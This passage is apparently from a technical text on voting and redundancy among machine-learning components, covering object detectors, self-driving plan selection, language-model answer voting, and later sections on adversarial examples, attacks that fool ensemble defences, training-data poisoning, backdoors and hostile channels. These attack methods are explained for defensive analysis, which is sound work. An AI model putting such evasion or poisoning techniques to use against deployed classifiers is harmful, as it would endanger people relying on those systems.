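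Bloomfield and Rushby would use diverse learned components to reduce how often a simpler, thoroughly verified backup has to act. In an example from *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a car's main system mistakes an obstacle for a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A second learned system detects the obstacle without identifying it and changes lanes early. If both systems miss the obstacle, a conventional emergency brake with its own radar still stops the car.

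The second system then only has to make emergency braking rarer, which a team can measure in ordinary test drives. Suppose the car would otherwise make an emergency stop once in 1,000 encounters with an obstacle, and the second system is supposed to reduce this to once in 10,000. About 30,000 encounters without an emergency stop would be enough to support that claim with 95 percent confidence.

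## Voting on detected objects, driving plans and text

The voters described so far receive one reading or one label from each channel, and these can be compared directly. Many systems produce more complex outputs, such as a list of objects in a picture, a path around an obstacle or a paragraph of text. Two such outputs are rarely identical, even when both are right. Before a voter can count agreement, it has to match the parts of the outputs that refer to the same thing.

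### Matching boxes

An *object detector* outputs a list of rectangular boxes around the objects it finds in a picture, each with a class label and a score. Suppose one detector reports three cars and another reports two cars and a cyclist. Nothing in the two lists indicates which boxes mark the same object, and the edges of the two detectors' boxes for the same car usually differ by a few pixels.

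The usual measure of overlap is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. If two boxes are 12 pixels wide and one lies 4 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8 pixels of width and cover 16, so the IoU is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, two boxes of equal size therefore still match if one is shifted sideways by up to a third of its width. That is 100 pixels for a nearby car 300 pixels wide, but only 4 for a distant pedestrian 12 pixels wide.

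The threshold works like the tolerance in a vote on numbers. If it is too high, the voter treats one object as two, and if it is too low, the voter merges two people walking side by side into one object.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, by Nagao and Machida, uses a procedure that it credits to Casado-García and Heras:

1. Put the boxes from all N detectors into one list.
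2. Group the boxes that have the same class and overlap enough.
3. Keep or drop each group according to how many boxes it contains.

The *affirmative* rule keeps every group, the *consensus* rule keeps groups with at least N/2 boxes, and the *unanimous* rule keeps only groups with N boxes. The table shows how many detectors must find an object under each rule.

| Detectors | Affirmative | Consensus | Unanimous |
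|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

These are k-out-of-n votes on whether an object exists. With two detectors, the consensus rule is the same as the affirmative one, and with four it accepts a tie. A detector votes against an object by not reporting it, so a broken detector that outputs nothing looks the same as a working one facing an empty road. The vote also has no undecided outcome, so when the voter drops a group, the rest of the system can't tell that any detector reported an object there.

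### Averaging boxes

The three rules decide whether an object exists but not exactly where it is. One option is *non-maximum suppression*, which keeps the box with the highest score and deletes the others that overlap it. Solovyev, Wang and Gabruseva (2019), in *Weighted boxes fusion*, proposed averaging the boxes instead:

1. Sort all the boxes by score, from highest to lowest.
2. Compare each box with the fused boxes found so far. If its IoU with one of them is above a threshold (0.55 worked well), add it to that group. Otherwise, start a new group.
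3. After each addition, recalculate the fused box. Each edge is the average of the edges in the group, weighted by score, and the fused score is the plain average of the scores.
4. At the end, multiply each fused score by the number of boxes in the group (counting at most N) and divide it by N.

For example, one of three detectors puts the left edge of a car at pixel 100 with a score of 0.9, another puts it at 104 with a score of 0.6, and the third misses the car. The fused edge is at (0.9 × 100 + 0.6 × 104)/1.5 = 101.6. The average score is 0.75, which the last step reduces to 0.5. A box that only one detector reports, with a score of 0.9, gets 0.3. The vote therefore scales the score, and a later threshold of, say, 0.4 would keep the car and drop the other box.

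Researchers usually measure detectors by *mean average precision* (mAP). To compute it, they go down a detector's list of boxes from highest score to lowest. At each point, *precision* is the share of boxes so far that match a real object, and *recall* is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes. A perfect detector has an mAP of 1.

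On COCO, a large collection of photographs, two detectors scored 0.513 and 0.521 separately. Together, they scored 0.527 with non-maximum suppression and 0.534 with weighted boxes fusion. On a different collection, four versions of another detector scored at most 0.518 separately. Together, they scored 0.544 with suppression and 0.567 with fusion. Roughly half of each gain came from pooling the detectors and the rest from averaging their boxes. Solovyev and colleagues tuned the settings on the same pictures they used for the COCO comparison, which probably raised every method's score a little. But a combination of seven detectors did as well on separate test pictures (0.564) as on the tuning set (0.561). The researchers recommend such combinations for uses that don't need results in real time, which limits their value in a car.

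### Five cameras and five detectors

Nagao and Machida tested the three voting rules in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one experiment, a single detector, YOLOv8n, processed pictures from up to five cameras, one in the centre of the car and the others 0.3 or 0.6 metres to either side. In the other, up to five detectors processed the centre camera's pictures. Each camera took 2,000 pictures.

They also measured *coverage*. For each picture, they listed all the real objects and all the false boxes from any channel, and calculated the share of this list that at least one channel got right. A channel gets a real object right if it detects the object, and a false box right if it doesn't output that box.

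| Channels | Coverage | mAP, affirmative | mAP, consensus | mAP, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre camera, YOLOv8n | 0.806 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| Two cameras | 0.845 | 0.436 | 0.436 | 0.332 |
| Three cameras | 0.867 | 0.434 | 0.402 | 0.331 |
| Four cameras | 0.886 | 0.406 | 0.394 | 0.308 |
| Five cameras | 0.903 | 0.387 | 0.374 | 0.308 |
| Two detectors | 0.904 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.521 |
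| Three detectors | 0.932 | 0.584 | 0.560 | 0.481 |
| Four detectors | 0.950 | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.493 |
| Five detectors | 0.956 | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |

More cameras increased coverage but made the combined output worse under every rule. The increase means less than it seems, because adding a channel can never reduce coverage. If a picture contains four objects and a detector finds three, coverage is 0.75. Adding a useless detector that finds none of the objects and outputs four false boxes lengthens the list to eight items. The missed object is the only item both detectors get wrong, so coverage rises to 0.875.

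Comparing boxes from different viewpoints probably caused most of the fall in mAP. Nagao and Machida judged every camera against the objects as they appear from the centre camera, and describe no step that maps the boxes to a common view. By this standard, the cameras 0.3 metres to the side scored only 0.394 and 0.385 on their own, and those 0.6 metres to the side scored 0.206 and 0.243.

A drop of this kind follows from simple geometry. If two parallel cameras are a distance b apart, the box around an object of width w shifts between their images by b/w of its own width. This fraction doesn't depend on the object's distance, because the shift and the box shrink together. For a car 1.8 metres wide seen from behind, the boxes from the centre camera and one 0.3 metres to the side have an IoU of 0.71. At 0.6 metres the IoU is 0.5, exactly the threshold. For a pedestrian half a metre wide, it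 is 0.25 at 0.3 metres and zero at 0.6. Even a perfect detector on an outer camera would therefore fail on most pedestrians. The experiment shows what happens when a voter compares boxes from different views without converting them, but it provides little evidence on whether extra cameras help.

To compare the boxes properly, a designer has to convert them into positions in a shared frame, such as metres on the road. This requires each camera's mounting position and an estimate of each object's distance, which together model what each channel measures. Combining the channels is then sensor fusion, since their raw outputs don't measure the same quantity. A model is also necessary because a parked van may hide a pedestrian from the centre camera but not from a side camera. A majority vote would delete the pedestrian, even though every camera is working properly.

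Some designs combine voting and fusion. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a voter excludes perception models whose outputs deviate strongly from the others, and the system fuses the rest. A separate path without AI serves as a fallback. The voter needs the same care as in the pedestrian example, because the model it excludes may be the only one that is right.

The results for different detectors are easier to interpret, since all five processed the same pictures. Four detectors reached 0.609 under the consensus rule, compared with 0.588 for RetinaNet, the best single detector. Adding a fifth lowered the result to 0.559. There are two likely reasons:

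- **The fifth detector was the weakest.** SSD scored only 0.427 on its own. It also lowered the affirmative result, by 0.025, although that rule requires only one detector in either case.
- **The rule became stricter.** The consensus rule requires two detectors out of four but three out of five, which may explain why its result fell twice as far, by 0.050.

Nagao and Machida also tested all 21 pairs and 35 triples from a pool of seven detectors. Only three pairs and one triple beat RetinaNet alone under any rule, and the largest gain was about 0.005. The triple with the highest coverage, 0.947, reached an mAP of at most 0.557, which is lower than the 0.570 that one of its members scored alone.

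They suggest the affirmative or consensus rule when coverage is high, and the unanimous rule when all the channels are often right together. The second suggestion is based on the finding that triples whose members were more often right together had a higher mAP under the unanimous rule. But that rule had the lowest mAP in all 56 combinations, so this correlation doesn't support choosing it. A designer who cares more about phantom objects than missed ones might still prefer the unanimous rule, since mAP doesn't weigh the two errors by their danger.

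### Does every vote stay within the bounds?

Nagao and Machida claim that, for any voting strategy, a system's reliability lies between the rate at which all channels are right and the rate at which at least one is. They reason that voting cannot correct an error that all channels share and never discards an answer that all channels get right.

The upper bound holds for a rule that selects one of the channels' outputs, but weighted boxes fusion can exceed it because it averages boxes. Suppose the true box is 10 units wide and 10 high. One detector's box is 3 units too far right and 1 too high, and another's is 3 too far right and 1 too low. Each has an IoU of 0.46 with the true box, so both are wrong at a threshold of 0.5. Their IoU with each other is 0.67, so the method groups them. If their scores are equal, the vertical errors cancel and the averaged box has an IoU of 0.54 with the true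 box, which makes it correct. Solovyev and colleagues list this kind of correction as an advantage of averaging.

The lower bound can fail even under the unanimous rule. If one box is 3 units too far left and the other 3 too far right, both count as correct, because each has an IoU of 0.54 with the true box. But their IoU with each other is 0.25, so the voter puts them in separate groups and drops both. The lower bound therefore also requires the matching step to group correct boxes for the same object.

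Nagao and Machida define reliability as the probability that the system doesn't output an error. If a withheld answer doesn't count as an error, a classifier system that never answers has a reliability of 1, which is above the upper bound. The bounds are therefore guaranteed to hold only for voters that always answer, select one channel's output and return any answer that all channels agree on.

### Why plans can't be averaged

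Suppose a car approaches an obstacle and one program plans to pass 1.5 metres to its left, while another plans to pass 1.5 metres to its right. Either plan is safe, but averaging them would steer the car into the obstacle.

A median can be just as bad. Suppose a third program plans to stay in the middle and stop. The sideways positions are then −1.5, 0 and 1.5 metres, so the median is 0. If the first two plans pass the obstacle at 10 metres per second, the speeds there are 10, 10 and 0, so the median is 10. Taking the two medians separately sends the car straight into the obstacle at full speed. A majority vote doesn't help either, since all three plans are different.

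Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, uses a rule called *primary–guardian–fallback* for such decisions, which divides the work among three systems. The primary makes a plan. The guardian checks whether that plan is safe and feasible, but doesn't make one of its own. The car follows the primary's plan if the guardian accepts it, and the fallback's plan otherwise.

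For a yes-or-no decision, this is the same as a two-out-of-three vote. Suppose a camera is the primary, a radar the guardian and a lidar the fallback, and the car must decide whether to brake. If the camera and radar agree, the car follows them. If they disagree, it follows the lidar, which must agree with one of them. The simpler rule of braking whenever any sensor signals the need would triple the rate of unnecessary braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* (2025).

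Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, state a guarantee for plans too. If each system fails with probability at most ε and the failures are independent, the combination fails with a probability on the order of ε². If each fails with probability exactly ε, there are three ways to get a bad plan:

- The primary's plan is bad and the guardian accepts it, with probability ε².
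- The primary's plan is bad, the guardian rejects it and the fallback's plan is bad too, with probability ε²(1 − ε).
- The primary's plan is good, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback's plan is bad, also with probability ε²(1 − ε).

The total is 3ε² − 2ε³, the error probability of triple-modular redundancy. With ε = 0.001, it is about three in a million.

### What the guarantee needs

The three systems have different jobs, so they are unlikely to fail equally often. Let p be the probability of a bad plan from the primary and f that of a bad plan from the fallback. Let m be the probability that the guardian accepts a bad plan and a the probability that it rejects a good one. The failure probability is then

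pm + p(1 − m)f + (1 − p)af.

In an invented example, p is 0.001, m is 0.05, and a and f are both 0.01. The probability of failure is then about 0.00016, roughly a sixth of the primary's alone. Almost two thirds of the remaining failures come from the last term, in which the guardian rejects a good plan and the fallback makes a bad one. An overcautious guardian with a crude fallback can therefore cause most of the failures.

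The guardian's independence from the primary matters even more. If both rely on the same camera and the guardian misses half the obstacles the primary misses, m rises to 0.5 and the failure probability to 0.0006. *The Safety Shell* (2023) lists similar weaknesses in designs that check a planner against a second model of the surroundings. The check detects an error only if the second model doesn't contain the same error, false alarms cause unnecessary switches, and the fallback has limited abilities.

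An earlier Mobileye paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), weakens the independence assumption for a majority vote of three subsystems. It allows any two subsystems to fail together up to c times as often as they would if they were independent. If each subsystem fails with probability p, the majority fails with probability at most 3cp², because there are three pairs. The same bound applies to primary–guardian–fallback, because that design fails only when at least two of its three systems fail.

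This limit is lower than the error rate of a single subsystem only if 3cp is below 1. Doran and Reif's first pair of digit readers failed together about 117 times as often as independent readers would. With c = 117, each channel would have to err in fewer than about 0.28 percent of cases to meet this condition, and both readers erred more often than that.

Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* explains how the company tries to keep failures separate. Its cameras build one complete model of the surroundings, and its radar and lidar build another, whereas many companies fuse all their sensors into a single model. To get the probability that the whole system misses a critical object, Mobileye's safety methodology multiplies the probabilities that each model misses it, which is correct only if the errors are independent.

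Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also argue that one large network may learn to fuse sensors badly. In their artificial example, three sensors each err with probability ε, and two of them are much easier to learn from than the third. The network soon reaches an error of ε by relying on the easy sensors. The third sensor is useful only when the other two disagree, which happens in about 2ε of the examples, or one in 500 if ε is 0.001. Learning to use it therefore takes about 1/ε times as long as learning from it alone. Training a separate network for each sensor and taking a majority vote avoids the problem. The theorem is weak evidence about real cars because it covers only this artificial task and Mobileye has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

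The guarantee also depends on a clear definition of a bad plan. Mobileye acknowledges that two people can disagree about whether a car should yield at an intersection, though they will agree on whether there is a car ahead. It addresses this with a set of formal rules for safe distances, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024), the company adds that the system must avoid unreasonable risks even if it fails as rarely as human drivers.

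Switching between plans can be dangerous too. If the guardian rejects the primary's plan when the car is already halfway around the left side of an obstacle, a fallback plan to pass on the right is useless. The fallback has to continually plan from the car's current position, as the formula assumes.

*SafetyNet* (2021) tested a related design in simulation. A fallback layer checked a learned planner's plans and replaced unsafe ones, which reduced collisions by 95 percent and close calls by 40 percent but increased overly passive driving by 29.5 percent. The most common reasons for switching included plans that left the drivable surface or came into contact with the predicted path of another road user. Both faults are relatively easy to check for once the system has located everything around it, which is the main advantage of a guardian over a third planner.

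### Voting on answers and meanings

Two language models can give the same answer in completely different words, so the easiest way to vote is to ignore the explanations and compare only the final answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) had one model solve each problem many times, with some randomness in its wording and reasoning, and selected the most common final answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Current models are far better at such problems, but the method is still a standard point of comparison.

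Taking a plurality vote over repeated answers from one model helps only if the right answer is its most common one. If the model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and no wrong answer more than 30 percent of the time, the vote becomes more reliable as answers are added. But if one wrong answer comes up 45 percent of the time, adding answers makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

When there is no short final answer, a voter can group texts by meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's the capital, Paris" count as one answer. They also measured how widely a model's answers spread over the groups, and a voter can withhold an answer when the spread is wide. But another language model usually decides whether two texts mean the same, so the voter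 then includes a component that can make mistakes and is hard to verify.

### When voting between language models helps

Results from 2025 suggest that combining different models is often no better than using only the best one. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025), Li, Lin and colleagues had a language model merge several answers into one. On an instruction-following test, merging several answers from the best model did 6.6 percentage points better than merging answers from different models, because the weaker models lowered the average quality. Nogueira and colleagues found that no combination of models beat the strongest model alone on code.

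Discussion between models adds little to a vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared a plain majority vote with systems in which the models read each other's answers and revised their own. The vote alone accounted for most of the improvement that earlier work had credited to debate.

Voting is more promising when the system can withhold its answer and there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose three independent channels are each right 40 percent of the time. By the two-out-of-three formula, a majority vote on a yes-or-no question is right 35 percent of the time. If there are 100 equally likely wrong answers, at least two channels still agree on the right answer 35 percent of the time, but they agree on a wrong one only about 1 percent of the time. Otherwise the system gives no answer, so about 97 percent of the answers it does give are right.

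### Filtering before the vote

Matsuda, Machida and Lo (2026), in *Tail-aware N-version Machine Learning Models for Reliable API Recommendation*, tested a task of this kind. Their system recommends which ready-made functions a Java programmer should call next, and in what order. Two recommendations match only if the whole sequence is identical. The system works in four steps:

1. A classifier rejects requests that probably need rarely used functions, because the models have seen few examples of them. It rejected 51.6 percent of the test requests.
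2. Three or five models each propose a sequence.
3. A filter removes doubtful proposals, for example those that contain a rarely used function.
4. The system outputs a sequence if a majority of the remaining proposals agree on it, and otherwise gives no answer.

The next table gives some of the published rates as shares of all requests. The three models are CodeT5, MulaRec and UniXcoder. All the votes include the first step, and the filter is the one that removes rarely used functions.

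| System | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MulaRec, the best single model | 46.3% | 53.7% | 0% |
| Three models, no filter | 26.4% | 5.5% | 68.1% |
| Three models, with filter | 16.2% | 3.1% | 80.7% |
| Five models, no filter | 25.8% | 5.2% | 69.0% |
| Five models, with filter | 16.8% | 10.8% | 72.4% |

Without the filter, 82.7 percent of the three models' joint answers were right, although each model alone was right less than half the time. The first step contributed little to this, raising MulaRec's accuracy only from 46.3 to 52.2 percent. The 82.7 percent is well below the 97 percent in the example above, probably because the models make some of the same mistakes. By the penalty calculation used for the digit readers, the vote is better than MulaRec alone if a wrong recommendation is more than about 1.4 times as bad as no recommendation.

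The filter is much harder to justify. With three models, it raised the share of given answers that were correct from 82.7 to 83.8 percent, the paper's best result, but it also removed well over a third of the right answers. It is worthwhile only if a wrong recommendation is more than about 5.3 times as bad as no recommendation. That seems unlikely for a programming aid, and Matsuda and colleagues note that even wrong recommendations can contain useful hints.

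With five models, the filter doubled the share of wrong answers. Matsuda and colleagues explain that it discards proposals that could have been right, but this explains only the loss of right answers. If a sequence still needed three votes after filtering, removing proposals could not produce more wrong answers, so the number of votes required must have fallen. For example, two models that agree on a wrong sequence are a minority of five, but they become a majority once the filter removes two of the others. A designer can avoid this by keeping the required number of votes fixed.

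They also tried to answer some of the requests on which the models disagreed. When no sequence had a majority, the system chose the proposal whose functions had the best record in earlier tests, if its score was at least 0.9. With three models and no filter, this added answers for 2.2 percent of the requests, but only about 15 percent of those answers were right. The scores came from each model's general record with those functions and were far too high for requests on which the models disagreed.

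## Attacks on the classifiers and on the vote

The failures described so far were accidents. An attacker instead searches for inputs on which the channels fail together. How much a voter can do about it depends on what the attacker controls:

- An attacker who alters the input, for example with a sticker on a road sign, reaches every channel at once. The voter masks the attack only if enough channels still read the altered input correctly.
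- An attacker who corrupts the training data reaches every channel that learns from it. The voter can mask the damage if the bad examples affect only a few channels.
- An attacker who controls a channel can make it output anything. This is close to the broken sensor that engineers designed voters for, except that a hostile channel picks the most harmful output.

### Why one altered picture fools several networks

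An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier misclassify it. In tests on images, researchers usually set a limit, ε, on how much any pixel value may change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.03 allows a change of about 8 of the 256 brightness levels, which is hard to see.

The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error, and moves every pixel by ε in that direction. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) is a stronger attack that takes many smaller steps, recalculates the directions after each one, and keeps each pixel's total change within ε. Both methods need access to the network's internals. An attacker without that access can make the picture using another network and hope it *transfers*, meaning it also fools the target.

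Such pictures transfer surprisingly often. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes this to faint patterns in the pixels that help to predict the class but that a small change can reverse. These patterns come from the data, so different networks trained on similar data tend to rely on the same ones. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) qualifies this explanation. Ordinary networks don't necessarily share many features, even when their designs are similar. But pictures made on a network that is slightly resistant to attack transfer very well, so an attacker can improve transfer by using such a network to make them.

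The effect of an attack on a vote can depend heavily on which classifiers the attack targets. Suppose two simple classifiers add up all the pixels in a picture, some with a plus sign and some with a minus, and use the same sign for 70 percent of the pixels. An attack on the first classifier moves every pixel in the direction that pushes that classifier toward an error. For the second classifier, 70 percent of these changes are harmful and 30 percent are helpful, so the net effect is only 40 percent as large. If an error takes 60 percent of the full effect, only the first classifier fails, and a voter that requires agreement gives no answer. But an attacker who knows both classifiers can change only the pixels on which their signs match. Each classifier then receives 70 percent of the full effect, and both fail.

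In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the attacker looks for inputs with a high θ, which most networks get wrong. Networks that rarely fail together on ordinary pictures may therefore still fail together often on pictures that an attacker has chosen.

### The traffic-sign networks under attack

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* also attacks its three networks and compares the voting rules on the altered pictures. The table shows accuracy on the German signs with ε = 0.03 and the number of severe errors under PGD.

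| System | Normal pictures | FGSM | PGD | Severe errors, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 94.28% | 92.95% | 46.90% | 539 |
| VGG16 alone | 97.34% | 96.50% | 56.77% | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.16% | 97.32% | 55.47% | 118 |
| Majority | 97.89% | 97.66% | 61.74% | 338 |
| Label vote, risk weights | 98.16% | 97.82% | 60.74% | 62 |
| Label vote, GPT-4o weights | 98.29% | 98.10% | 60.90% | 63 |
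| Score sum, no weights | 98.34% | 98.07% | 61.85% | 66 |
| Score sum, risk weights | 98.35% | 98.15% | 62.20% | 48 |
| Score sum, GPT-4o weights | 98.61% | 98.40% | 62.36% | 58 |

FGSM hardly affected the votes. PGD lowered their accuracy by 36 to 37 percentage points, but they were still about 4 to 6 points more accurate than the best single network. The researchers conclude that voting makes the system much more robust.

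The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the voters and the single networks can't have been tested on the same pictures. With the risk weights, the label vote always gives EfficientNetB0's label, so the two must score the same on the same pictures. They do score the same on normal pictures, but under PGD the vote is right on 60.74 percent and EfficientNetB0 on 55.47 percent.

The researchers don't state which network they used to make the pictures for the vote, and they describe no attack on the combined output. AlexNet's results are the same in both parts of the experiment, so the researchers probably made the pictures for the vote on AlexNet and tested each of the other two networks separately on pictures made for it. Raising ε to 0.05 lowered AlexNet's accuracy to 41.62 percent but left every vote within about 0.1 points of its earlier result, which fits this explanation.

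If so, the attack targeted one of the three channels and reached the others only by transfer. EfficientNetB0 must have scored 60.74 percent on those pictures, so the best vote improved on it by only 1.6 points, or about 100 of the 6,315 pictures. On ArTS, the other set of signs, the majority vote scored 90.98 percent under PGD, lower than the 91.69 percent scored by the copy of EfficientNetB0.

An attacker who targeted all three networks could probably do more damage, as in the example with the shared pixels, so about 62 percent is closer to an upper limit on the system's accuracy under attack than to an estimate of it.

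The severe errors show that the attack often made the networks disagree. The majority vote made 338 of these errors, and the label vote with GPT-4o's weights made 63. Since the two rules differ only in their tie-breaker, the networks must have given three different labels to at least 275 pictures. A voter that could withhold its answer would have avoided those errors.

### Attackers who know about the defence

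Disagreement can therefore reveal an attack, but an attacker who expects such a check can try to make the channels agree on a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether several weak defences make a strong one. They attacked *feature squeezing*, among other defences. This method runs a classifier on the original picture, a version with fewer shades and a smoothed version, and rejects the picture if the scores for any two versions differ too much. Xu and colleagues, who developed it, had reported 99.74 percent accuracy at telling attacked pictures from normal ones on a mixed set of handwritten digits, but the attackers in that test didn't know about the defence.

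He and colleagues attacked the system knowing how the defense worked. They searched for pictures that the classifier misread in the same way with and without squeezing, so the scores agreed and the system accepted the wrong answer. The strongest form of the first check turns every pixel black or white, and fooling the classifier despite this took an average distortion of 3.86, compared with 1.38 without it. Distortion here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so over a digit's 784 pixels these figures correspond to typical changes of about 0.14 and 0.05 per pixel. The combined check was not much harder to fool than this single one.

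He and colleagues had similar success against a set of specialist classifiers and against three attack detectors developed by different researchers. Fooling all three detectors together required barely more distortion than fooling the strongest one alone. He and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples transfer between defences as they do between networks.

Later results mostly agree. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) observe that most defences based on several networks remain vulnerable to attacks designed for them. They had more success with networks that each learn a different way of dividing the classes into two groups. The voter then picks the class whose expected answers are closest to those the networks gave. This forces diversity, and it may work because networks that answer different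 questions are less likely to learn the same patterns. Training these networks on attacked pictures made them even more robust.

Results outside image recognition are mixed. In *NatGVD* (2025), a majority vote of three programs that look for security flaws in source code gave some protection, but it could raise too many false alarms for practical use. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) tested eight kinds of attack on programs that detect intruders in computer networks. A group of classifiers trained on examples of altered traffic reduced the average share of attacks that passed as normal from 41 to 3 percent. However, all the attacks were developed on a separate model and then transferred, so the 3 percent doesn't apply to an attacker who targets the group itself.

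### Corrupted training data

If several networks learn from the same pictures, one bad example can affect all of them, and the voter can't be relied on to mask the damage. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, avoid this by giving each network its own share of the data:

1. A fixed formula, such as the sum of a picture's pixel values, assigns each training picture to one of k groups.
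2. A separate network learns from each group.
3. The networks vote, and the class with the most votes wins. Ties go to the class with the lower number.

Adding or removing one training picture affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. The formula that assigns pictures to groups must depend only on the picture itself, because otherwise one extra picture could move others into different groups.

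Suppose 100 networks vote on a sign, with 61 votes for "stop", 30 for "give way" and 9 for other classes. Each vote that moves from "stop" to "give way" reduces the gap of 31 by two. After 15 changes "stop" still wins by 46 to 45, but a sixteenth would reverse the result. In general, the number of votes an attacker can switch without changing the result is half the gap, rounded down. If a tie would go to the second class, the designer subtracts one from the gap before halving it.

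Adding or removing any 15 pictures therefore cannot change the answer. Altering a picture counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one group and may add the new version to another, so the guarantee covers only seven alterations.

Accuracy is lower because each network sees so little data. The last column of the next table gives the number of changes at which half of the test pictures still have a correct and guaranteed answer. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

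| Task | Networks | Pictures per network | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

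With more networks, an attacker has to change more votes, but weaker networks also agree less, which narrows the gap in votes. On the digits, the first effect was stronger. On the traffic signs, doubling the number of networks to 100 reduced the tolerated changes from 20 to 4. Each of the 100 networks had only about nine examples of each of the 43 kinds of sign. Even the version that tolerated 20 changes got 11 percent of the signs wrong, compared with 2 to 6 percent for the three networks in the previous experiment, which each learned from the whole training set.

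The method loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only the labels. Every network can then learn general features from all the pictures without their labels, and use only its own group's labels to learn the classes. With 400 networks, this version classified 95.80 percent of the traffic signs correctly and tolerated 176 changed labels.

The guarantee also covers *backdoors*, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). In a backdoor attack, corrupted examples train a network to react to a hidden mark, such as a small yellow square, which the attacker later puts on a real sign. The guarantee applies as long as the mark has no effect without the corrupted examples. It doesn't cover ordinary adversarial examples, and it ensures only that the answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong because 61 networks are wrong for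 some other reason.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several networks, chosen in a controlled pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much corruption any method can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, both methods come within a constant factor of that limit when they use the most data-efficient way of training, so there may not be much more to gain.

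A small system can use the same principle. Doran and Reif trained two copies of a digit reader on separate halves of the data. If an attacker corrupts only one half, a voter that requires the copies to agree withholds its answer whenever the corruption causes an error in one copy alone. The sum rule that Doran and Reif used gives no such protection.

### One hostile channel

How much one hostile channel can influence the vote depends mainly on whether the voter limits the size of that channel's output. In an invented example, four honest classifiers each slightly prefer A, with probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A network computes these probabilities from *raw scores*, which can be any size. Each honest classifier's raw scores are 0.4 for A and 0 for B. An attacker controls a fifth classifier and wants the voter to choose B.

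| Rule | Hostile output | Total or median for A | Total or median for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label vote | B | 4 | 1 | A |
| Sum of probabilities | A 0, B 1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | B |
| Sum of raw scores | A 0, B 100 | 1.6 | 100 | B |
| Median of probabilities | A 0, B 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | A |

In both the label vote and the sum of probabilities, the hostile channel can reduce the honest channels' lead by at most 1. Four honest votes give A a lead of 4, but four probabilities of 0.6 give it a lead of only 0.8. The sum is therefore easier to overturn when the honest channels are unsure. With raw scores, the hostile channel can reduce the lead by any amount, so it can always decide the result.

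As with thermometers, the median stays within the range of the honest channels' scores as long as they are in the majority. But a hostile channel can still move the median within that range. If four honest classifiers score a class at 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, a very low fifth score makes the median 0.3 and a very high one makes it 0.6. When the honest channels disagree this much, the hostile one may decide the result.

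A hostile channel can also prevent an answer. If two channels have to agree, either one can make every result undecided, which in some systems would stop the vehicle or shut down the plant. In a two-out-of-three vote, one hostile channel can prevent an answer only when the other two disagree.

Weights give an attacker another target. In the traffic-sign system, an attacker who controlled EfficientNetB0 would control every output of the label vote with risk weights. Basing the weights on past performance doesn't prevent this, because a hostile channel can give correct outputs until the attack. If a trained component sets the weights for each input, an attacker may be able to fool it too. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) warns that the component may then give more weight to the channels that are easiest to fool.

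### Trimmed averages and the margin

A designer who wants to keep the information in the scores can limit a hostile classifier's influence by trimming. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which several organisations keep their own classifiers and a central server combines the answers. Up to f of the n classifiers can be hostile, where f is less than half of n, and different ones can be hostile each time. All scores must be valid probabilities. The *trimmed mean* removes the f highest and f lowest scores for each class and averages the rest.

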